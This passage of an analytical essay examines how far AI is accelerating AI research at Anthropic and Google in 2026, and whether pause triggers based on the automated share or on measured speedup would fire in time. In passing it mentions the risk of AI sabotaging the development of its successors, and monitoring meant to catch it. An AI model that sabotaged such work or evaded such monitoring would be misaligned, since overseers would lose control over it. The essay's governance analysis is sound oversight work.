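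The index also covers only well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's models are nearing the top scores on many of its benchmarks. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models as well. Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding what a laboratory should study next, could be slower or faster than the index indicates.

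### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, but other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Bot Mutiny also reports that METR considered the whole judgment substantially uncertain.

If progress was 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast. The table shows the labor uplift and automated share that this speedup implies under Greenblatt's rule, assuming that experiment compute grew no faster than before. The other rows show the same calculation for the alternative estimates.

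| Measured pace | Pace from AI alone | Research speedup | Labor uplift | Smallest automated share under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 19% |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 74% |
| 2.9 | 2.52 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 88% |

After eleven weeks of inside access, the minimum automated share could therefore still be anywhere from a fifth to nearly nine tenths. The central row fits the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in March better than it fits their more recent reports. By November, according to Cotra, staff informally estimated that internal models gave them an uplift of about 12 times. Under Greenblatt's rule, a 12-fold uplift would make progress about three times as fast, which is at the top of the range METR considered plausible.

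The 12-fold figure could still be right if much of the extra labor only made up for ideas getting harder to find, as in Cotra's own calculation. It could also be too high, as developers' estimates were in METR's early trial.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. Readers who doubt the 1.9 can look at the public models' scores, but the share due to AI rests on METR's judgment.

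According to the published findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw early signs that it might do so soon. Even so, models were improving about twice as fast. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Amdahl's law is compatible with these findings, because a doubling is far below the limit it sets for a laboratory that has automated most of its work. The law would noticeably constrain progress only later, if people still had to do those important parts while everything around them sped up.

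### No significant acceleration at Google

*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for a model released that October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. "End-to-end" means the whole process of producing a better model, rather than single steps such as writing code. Google also found that AI was automating some components of the research but people remained involved.

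Meanwhile, the share of its code changes with heavy AI involvement (around 75 percent) rose from nearly 44 percent in April to 91 percent in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But about 88 percent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. If the 91 and 88 percent figures describe the same changes, at least 79 percent of those changes had both heavy AI involvement and repeated human input.

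Another Google figure changed much less over the same months. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai said in April that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50 percent the previous fall. In October, Google put AI's share of production code at over 75 percent. Someone following only that figure would have thought that automation had nearly levelled off, even though heavy AI involvement had doubled.

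Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, gave AI more of the credit. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was true of both the quality of the models and the speed of their release, though Kavukcuoglu did not say that the process ran without people.

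The interview and the safety report can both be accurate. If ideas had become so much harder to find that people alone would have made progress at 80 percent of the old rate, and AI restored it to 100 percent, AI would be a major factor in the result even though progress was no faster than before. The situation may also have changed between October and late November. Besides, a newspaper interview is much weaker evidence than an index, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for the speedup. The pace of releases can't be used to estimate one, because the four Gemini 4 models Google released between 13 October and 18 November had different trade-offs between speed and depth and did not each improve on the last.

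### The work left to people

Google's figure of 88 percent could by itself explain why automating so much code did not visibly speed up research. That depends on how much human time a guided change still takes. The table uses Greenblatt's rule again and assumes that coding used to fill half of the research hours, that AI helps only with coding, and that the 12 percent of changes that are not guided now take people no time.

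| Human time on a guided change, compared with before AI | Labor uplift | Pace of capability progress |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 1.13 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 1.27 |

An increase of 4 or 13 percent would be hard to see in an index of benchmark scores, and Google could fairly call it insignificant. Even a 27 percent increase might not stand out over a few months.

The same assumptions fail for Anthropic. If coding had filled half of working hours and then took no time, labor uplift would be 2 and progress would be 1.3 times as fast, well short of the 1.72 times that METR's central figures attribute to AI. So either AI also speeds up much of the other work at Anthropic, or researchers have found ways to use plentiful code in place of scarcer work. In July, the uplift from coding agents alone was above 2 in all of Kwa's models, provided that code was as good and as concise as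 before.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic has less human work left than Google. Anthropic rated 26 percent of its research and development as led by AI in August, while 12 percent of code changes at Google needed no repeated human help. Anthropic's figure covers all research and weights tasks by hours, while Google's counts code changes. AI also still works under supervision when it leads a task at Anthropic, so Google might count the same task as needing human guidance. The written findings for the two companies are almost identical, since METR and Google both found that AI had automated parts of the research and that people were still needed.

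### Computing power

A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain why Google fell behind. Its parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Much of Alphabet's spending goes to search, cloud customers and other products, so these figures don't show how many chips each researcher can use. Still, with spending on that scale, it is hard to argue that Google had too few chips for AI's help to matter.

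Google's one sign of acceleration was that its Argon model was above the trend. Extra compute weakens that evidence, because chips and organisational investment, rather than AI, may explain the result.

Compute may have produced part of the acceleration at Anthropic that METR credited to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute also matters, and Tadepalli's estimate that AI caused less than half of the acceleration depends on it. METR had planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The check might have narrowed the range of possible values for experiment compute, though it would not necessarily have settled the amount.

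Google had one model above the trend and attributed this to compute and investment. Anthropic had a series of models above the trend, which METR attributed mostly to AI. A series is better evidence than a single model that something changed, but neither reveals the cause.

### Differences in measurement

Some of the contrast may come from differences in measurement. Each company has its own index, and METR's estimates of the speedup at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 for the same set of models, depending on the choice of analysis. Google might call a speedup at the low end of that range insignificant.

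The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company's models improve at a rate of 1 until October 2025, at 1.5 for the next six months and at 2 after that. The final rate is twice the rate before October but only 1.33 times the rate in the six months just before it, so using the later baseline would understate the full speedup. METR warned of the opposite error, that its estimate would be too high if Anthropic's progress had been unusually slow before October 2025.

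Companies also choose how to describe an uncertain result. In August, according to Brinsa, Anthropic published a report that called the speedup from AI significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The distinction mattered to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at a doubling.

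Google's "no significant acceleration" is also the company's own description, and no outside team has published a comparable assessment of its internal data. An outside team might have agreed with that description. But anyone who knew only Anthropic's public wording in August would have thought the two companies were more alike than they were.

### The delay before research shows up in models

Kavukcuoglu's remarks are consistent with Google's research having sped up too late to affect the October report. Suppose each new model contains the results of six months of research, and AI doubles the speed of that research one month before the model is finished. The model then contains seven months' worth of progress instead of six, only 17 percent more. A model finished five months later would contain 12 months' worth.

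At Google, the share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from under half to nearly all between April and September, so much of the research behind an October model would have been done before the share was that high. Anthropic's automation began earlier. Its staff were already merging 2.5 times as much code per person in the last quarter of 2025, and its measured acceleration dates from about then.

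Progress at Anthropic sped up in October 2025, but if better models normally arrive several months after automation, it should have sped up in 2026. METR's view that other factors helped at the beginning would explain the early start, but it would also make that start poor evidence for the length of the delay.

Delay is the easiest of the possible explanations to test. Google's index should start rising faster in the first half of 2027 if delay was the main reason. If the index stays on its old trend even though AI is heavily involved in nearly every code change, delay will look much less likely, and the human guidance that most changes still need will look more important.

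### Inferring speed from the share of code

With AI writing 80 percent of the code at one company and 75 percent at the other, the predicted speedup was about 1.2 times for both. That prediction is far too low for Anthropic if METR's central estimate is right, and may be slightly too high for Google. Greenblatt made a similar forecast by another method, expecting a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

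Broader measures of automation do not narrow the prediction much. Under Greenblatt's rule, Anthropic's figure of 26 percent of work led by AI gives a speedup of at most 1.1x, while its figure of over 90 percent for work in which AI at least collaborates gives 2.7x if treated as exactly 90. METR's figure of 1.9x lies between them. A government that had only these shares in August could not have known whether Anthropic had barely sped up or nearly tripled its pace, though anyone who already knew the answer could choose a definition of automation that fits it.

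Mowshowitz is more optimistic about such data and thinks that extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures would have led to a similar result. He cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation uses past automation to predict further automation. Estimating how much faster research would go takes more assumptions, about compute and the remaining human work. Google's figures for heavy AI involvement rose even more steeply over five months, but the company still reported a steady rate of progress.

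Anthropic and Google show that a laboratory can report a high share of AI-written code without reporting faster progress. Comparing them can't show how much faster a laboratory would go for each additional percentage point, or which of the explanations accounts for the difference. The two companies differ in size, products, compute, how early they adopted AI agents, and who did the measuring, so almost any of these could be the cause. The comparison also doesn't show that the automated share is a bad predictor when measured properly, because only Anthropic has published anything close to the hours-weighted share that Amdahl's law needs.

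## When a share trigger fires

A government that wanted AI companies to pause before their research became dangerously fast could write the rule in two ways. Under a share trigger, the pause would start once AI did a set share of the research, such as 90 percent. Under a speed trigger, it would start once progress reached a set multiple of its earlier pace. A share trigger helps only if AI reaches the set share before research becomes dangerously fast, which depends on how much each level of automation speeds up research.

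### The share at which research doubles

Under Greenblatt's rule, the research speedup is the labor uplift raised to the power 0.55, as long as experiment compute stays fixed. Doubling the speed of research therefore takes a labor uplift, U, of

U = 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5

If AI does its tasks instantly, Amdahl's law gives this uplift when people still do about 28 percent of the original work, so research doubles in speed at an automated share of 72 percent. If AI takes some time over its tasks, it has to do more of them. Solving Amdahl's formula for the share gives

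p = (1 − 1/U) / (1 − 1/s)

which is 80 percent when AI is ten times as fast as people. A laboratory that can replace human work with automated work needs less automation. At σ = 1 the uplift is s^p, so p = ln U / ln s, which is 55 percent at s = 10.

| Event | Labor uplift needed | Amdahl's law, instant AI | Amdahl's law, s = 10 | σ = 1, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research twice as fast | 3.5 | 72% | 80% | 55% |
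| Capability progress twice as fast (Greenblatt's weights) | 5.3 | 81% | 90% | 72% |
| Research three times as fast | 7.4 | 86% | 96% | 87% |
| Capability progress twice as fast (Cotra's estimate) | 10 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

In all three cases, a trigger at 90 percent would fire after research had doubled in speed. With instant AI, research would already be going 3.5 times as fast. The trigger would also fire after research had tripled in speed, except under Amdahl's law with AI only ten times as fast as people.

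The trigger works better as a signal that overall capability progress has doubled. If doubling takes a tenfold uplift, as Cotra estimates, and AI works instantly, the trigger fires just as the pace doubles. With Greenblatt's lower figure of 5.3, it fires on time at s = 10 under Amdahl's law and late in the other two cases.

How many months late the trigger would fire depends on how fast the human remainder is shrinking. With instant AI, the remainder has to fall from 28 to 10 percent between the doubling of research and the trigger. That would take about 18 months if the remainder halves every year, as Anthropic's internal figures suggest, and five months if it halves every 3.3 months, as Tadepalli's central estimates imply.

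The right level also depends on the exponent on labor. At 0.7, one end of the range Greenblatt finds plausible, the speed of research doubles at an automated share of 63 percent with instant AI. At 0.3, it doubles at 90 percent, so the same trigger would fire on time. More chips would lower the share needed. If a laboratory doubled its experiment compute, a twofold labor uplift would double the speed of research, which takes an automated share of only 50 percent.

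### Measurement errors

Suppose a laboratory can measure its automated share to within three percentage points. If it reports 90 percent, the true figure lies between 87 and 93, and the limit on labor uplift lies between 7.7 and 14.3. Research could be going from 3.1 to 4.3 times as fast. If the human remainder halves every year, a reading three points too high would start the pause about four and a half months early, and one three points too low about six months late. If AI is only ten times as fast as people, the uplift lies in a narrower range, between 4.6 and 6.1.

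Measuring the share in the wrong unit causes larger errors. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code but that research was not yet going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If coding used to take half of research hours, AI that instantly writes 90 percent of the code does 45 percent of the research. Under Amdahl's law, labor uplift is then at most 1.8, and research goes 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI wrote all the code, research would go only 1.5 times as fast. A trigger based on the share of code could therefore fire well before research had doubled in speed.

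A trigger based on the share of work led by AI has the opposite problem, since it may fire too late. That share was 26 percent at Anthropic in August, far below any trigger near 90 percent, although METR later estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before. A company under such a rule could also keep the share low by having a person formally direct each task.

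### Davidson's two warning signs

The most detailed pause proposal combines a speed trigger with a test of what AI can do. *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (Davidson, 2025) sets a danger threshold at AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress includes better algorithms, data, prompts, tools and fine-tuning. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every year, it would now fall to an eighth each year. Davidson compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without using more training compute, but starting from AI that is already extremely capable.

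He thinks a tripling would probably require AI to automate more than 75 percent of research tasks, though no pause depends on this estimate. If AI did exactly 75 percent of the tasks instantly, Amdahl's law would give a fourfold labor uplift, and research would be 2.1 times as fast. His "more than 75" is therefore consistent with the 86 percent in the table.

A company needs time to react, so Davidson wants it to pause before it reaches the danger threshold, unless it already has strong protections. These include security that could stop a state from stealing the model, monitoring that would catch AI sabotaging the development of its successors, and an outside body that approves high-stakes decisions. Either of two warning signs would start the pause.

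One condition for pausing is that the company has made three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the reason. Davidson chose such a long period to reduce the risk that a lucky streak triggers a pause. If AI is highly likely to be the cause, one year's progress in six months is enough. If the cause is unclear, the company should still pause for long enough to find out.

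Averaging over 18 months makes the rule fire late when research is speeding up. Suppose the speed of research doubles every year. By the time the company has made three years' progress in 18 months, research is going 3.2 times as fast as at the start, which is past the danger threshold. When the six-month version fires, research is going 2.4 times as fast. The shorter period works much better in the case Davidson worries about, but it requires stronger evidence that AI is the cause.

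METR's later estimate for Anthropic allows a rough test of the rule. The test assumes that the company's models improved 1.9 times as fast from October 2025 on, that training compute kept growing at its old rate, and that the earlier pace matched that of 2020–23. If algorithms used to supply half of all progress, software progress became 2.8 times as fast, and the 18-month rule would have fired in about August 2026. If they supplied two thirds, software progress became 2.35 times as fast, and the rule would have fired in about November 2026.

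The six-month version could have fired as early as the first months of 2026. But METR thought other factors probably contributed when progress first sped up, so Anthropic could hardly have called AI the highly likely cause then. Anthropic would also have needed to recognize the faster pace as it happened, whereas METR established it afterwards.

Davidson's other warning sign covers sudden jumps. A company tests whether AI can do many research tasks on its own, enough that it might soon triple the pace of software progress. He suggests ten tasks, and a company could argue that AI unable to do five of them won't speed up research much. It only has to be very implausible that AI could fail the test and still triple the pace, so the test doesn't have to predict the speedup.

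The elasticity formula supports this use of the test if the ten tasks represent the research as a whole. Under Amdahl's law, AI that does four of the ten gives an uplift of at most 1.7, and research goes 1.3 times as fast. At σ = 1, AI that does four of the ten would have to be about 150 times as fast as people to triple the speed of research. The choice of tasks is the weak point, because if the ten are harder than most research, AI could fail the test while doing most of the hours of research.

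A company might also find that its AI passes the test but doubt that the AI speeds up research much. Davidson would have the company pause, give the model to a few employees and measure their productivity with a randomized trial and a survey. If the company then decided to go ahead, it would review the decision monthly for six months and set itself a new test.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's rules were once closer to a share trigger. In early 2026 the company judged the danger mainly by whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now sets a threshold for automated AI research that is met if either the company's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that likely relate to automation.

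For the pace to count, Anthropic has to "observe or expect" aggregate capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

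The February version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one. Anthropic later explained that readers could take this to mean doubling either capability progress or researchers' productivity. If AI does its share of the work instantly, Amdahl's law implies that researchers become twice as productive when 50 percent of the work is automated, but doubling capability progress requires automating 81 to 90 percent. Since April, the policy has defined the threshold by capability progress.

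The policy gives an example in which training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, so their product grows ninefold. At double the pace, the product has to grow 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold in a year, which used to take three years. Research therefore has to go three times as fast, and this is the speed at which Davidson considers AI dangerous. Davidson would start the pause at a research speedup of 2, with an automated share of about 72 percent, whereas Anthropic's threshold would come at about 86 percent. (The two use different baselines, so the match is only approximate.)

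The condition of replacing all researchers is a share trigger set at 100 percent. If AI is very fast and takes over the work gradually, the pace of progress will double long before AI can replace everyone. Replacement would come first only if AI were slow or improved in one large jump. For example, AI that did all the work at only five times human speed would give a fivefold uplift, slightly less than the 5.3 needed to double capability progress with Greenblatt's weights.

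Reaching the threshold no longer commits Anthropic to stop. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the previous policy had a binary trigger that required the company to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it was certain the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026, partly because executives saw little sense in stopping alone while competitors continued.

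Crossing the threshold now leads to safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its public safety roadmap. These include doing ambitious security research, keeping complete logs of critical AI development work and using AI to search them for threats, and systematically testing the models' alignment. Anthropic must also get an outside review if it redacts important parts of its risk report.

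An appendix still contains a conditional pledge to delay. If Anthropic has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The pledge lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company in a close race could therefore cross the threshold without having to delay.

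### How Anthropic crossed it

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report treated the lack of full automation as enough reason to consider the risk low. METR marked its view of that inference as "uncertain", objecting that research could speed up dramatically before full automation. If AI did everything except choose the direction of the research, a task that used to take 20 percent of the hours, labor uplift could reach 5 and research could go 2.4 times as fast, even though AI couldn't fully replace any researcher.

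METR recommended that Anthropic also track earlier signs of progress, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs. Tests of single tasks were no longer much help. Anthropic's models were already near the top scores on most of its autonomy tests in February, and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had reached the same point by August. Once a model passes every task on a test, the test can't show whether the next model would speed up research much more.

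METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Almost four months later, then, the people with the best access to the data could not say with confidence whether the threshold had been crossed.

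Estimates of the current speedup rose quickly that autumn. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more in the safety report for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR estimated it at roughly two. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, over which the company changed its position. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it wrote that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed from current models.

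A day earlier, in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

Anthropic acted on expected progress, so it didn't have to wait for benchmark scores that reflect research done months before. But outsiders can't check the decision, because Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted its forecasts from METR's published assessment. A speed trigger that relies on expectations can fire earlier, but it also gives a company more discretion over when it fires. Anthropic used that discretion to declare the threshold met when it could probably have waited, which counts in its favour.

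The declaration did not itself slow the company down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that chief executive Dario Amodei had urged the whole industry in September to improve models more slowly. Anthropic presents its strictest measures as recommendations for all developers and writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.

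### Other companies and an expert panel

OpenAI slowed its work in 2026 for other reasons. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that OpenAI's model Astra might reach a critical level of hacking ability. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which contains its risk thresholds, and that new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs.

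A low share trigger would conflict with OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways to keep people involved in the process by which AI improves itself. OpenAI has since proposed that all leading developers accept a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show at each limit that their safeguards work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, and has not set the exact threshold.

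In October, a share trigger set low enough could have fired at Google because AI was automating components of the research, but a speed trigger would not have fired, because the company saw no significant acceleration overall.

Anthropic's policy sets no numerical share for automated research, and OpenAI's proposal doesn't contain one yet. Davidson's five tasks out of ten come closest, but they measure what AI can do in a test, not how much of a company's work it does. The 90 percent trigger is therefore hypothetical, and nobody has had to define how a regulator would count the share.

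The philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that a panel of leading experts decide when an intelligence explosion has begun, guided by technical benchmarks, investment in AI and economic indicators. The United States would commit in advance to pause frontier development for one month at that point, and would hold a convention to draft treaties on the problems that very fast progress would bring. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

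A panel could notice that a share measured in code was misleading, or that a company had chosen a flattering baseline, but it would still need the companies' data. Even METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic left a wide range of plausible speedups, so a panel would often have to decide while the answer was uncertain. A one-month pause also leaves the panel little time to decide. If research is going three times as fast as before, as much progress happens in two months of deliberation as used to happen in six.

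### Why the share can give earlier warning

When a company finishes a new model, it can test on the first day which research tasks the model can do. Staff hand over tasks in the following weeks, and the automated share rises. The research then speeds up, but the results appear in the next model's scores only months later. A speed trigger based on those scores uses the last of these signs to appear.

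The delay matters most if progress jumps. If a new model suddenly made research go three times as fast, a rule that requires three years' progress in 18 months would fire after nine months, when the laboratory had made progress that would have taken 27 months at the old pace. The six-month version would fire after three months. Measuring only every two months, as Davidson suggests, could add up to two months in either case, and waiting for the research to appear in a finished model would add more. Work records could show the change in the automated share within weeks.

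The share is also easier to extrapolate while it is still low. The steep rise in the share of work led by AI at Anthropic between March and August gave reason to expect a large change in how research was done, even though the share was still too low to allow much speedup under Amdahl's law. Forecasting when the share will reach 90 percent is much harder. If the share of work left to humans halved every year, AI's share would reach that level around the middle of 2029, but Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data puts research plausibly near full automation by the end of 2027.

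A share trigger has its own weakness when the share is already high, because automating the last bottleneck can speed up research a lot while barely changing the share. A rule set at 90 percent would at least have fired before then, but only if the company had measured the share in hours rather than tasks.

### Combining the two

The simplest case for testing a combination is steady automation. Suppose people do all the research at first, the share they do halves every six months, AI does its tasks instantly, and research follows Greenblatt's rule. The table leaves out any delay in measuring the speed.

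| Event | Month |
|---|---|
| AI does 50% of the work | 6 |
| AI does 70% of the work | 10 |
| Research goes twice as fast | 11 |
| A year's progress in the past six months | 14 |
| Research goes three times as fast | 17 |
| Three years' progress in the past 18 months | 19 |
| AI does 90% of the work | 20 |

A rule that required both a 90 percent share and three years' progress in 18 months would fire in month 20, three months after research reached Davidson's danger threshold. If either were enough, the pause would start in month 19, still two months after the threshold. With a 70 percent share and the six-month measure, a rule requiring both would fire in month 14, and one requiring either would fire in month 10. The levels matter more here than whether the rule requires both conditions or either one.

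The same levels do worse if people have to check much of the AI's work. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the research, but checking takes people 30 percent of the time the automated tasks used to take. Labor uplift is then 2.7, and research goes 1.7 times as fast. A rule that fires on either sign would pause a laboratory whose research had not doubled in speed. A rule that requires both would avoid this false alarm but miss the first months after a sudden jump, when only the share has risen.

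Giving the two signs different consequences avoids part of this problem. A high or quickly rising share could start an investigation that includes a randomized trial of how much AI speeds up researchers and access for an outside evaluator. Whether to pause would depend on the trial's results or on measured progress. In the steady example, an investigation that began at a 70 percent share would have seven months before research tripled in speed. After a sudden jump it could begin within weeks, so the trial would have to be quick. Davidson's proposal is stricter because the company stays paused while it investigates, which is safer if AI's abilities have just jumped.

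Anthropic's policy allows for such a step, saying that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible triggers for less demanding safeguards. The company's figures show how much the choice of measure would have mattered in 2026.

| Trigger | When it would have fired at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| AI writes 80% of merged code | By May 2026 |
| AI at least collaborates on 90% of the work | By August 2026 |
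| Three years' software progress in 18 months | About August to November 2026, on METR's estimate |
| Capability progress doubles, observed or expected | November 2026 |
| AI leads 90% of the work | Not close in August 2026, at 26% |

A rule that required both doubled progress and AI leading 90 percent of the work would not have fired in November. Starting an investigation when AI wrote 80 percent of merged code would have given about half a year's warning at Anthropic. At Google, a threshold of 75 percent of new code would have started an investigation in April, but even six months later there was no significant acceleration to find. An unnecessary investigation does far less harm than an unnecessary pause, so a regulator could use the share of automated work, an early but unreliable signal, to start an investigation and still require evidence of faster progress before ordering a pause.
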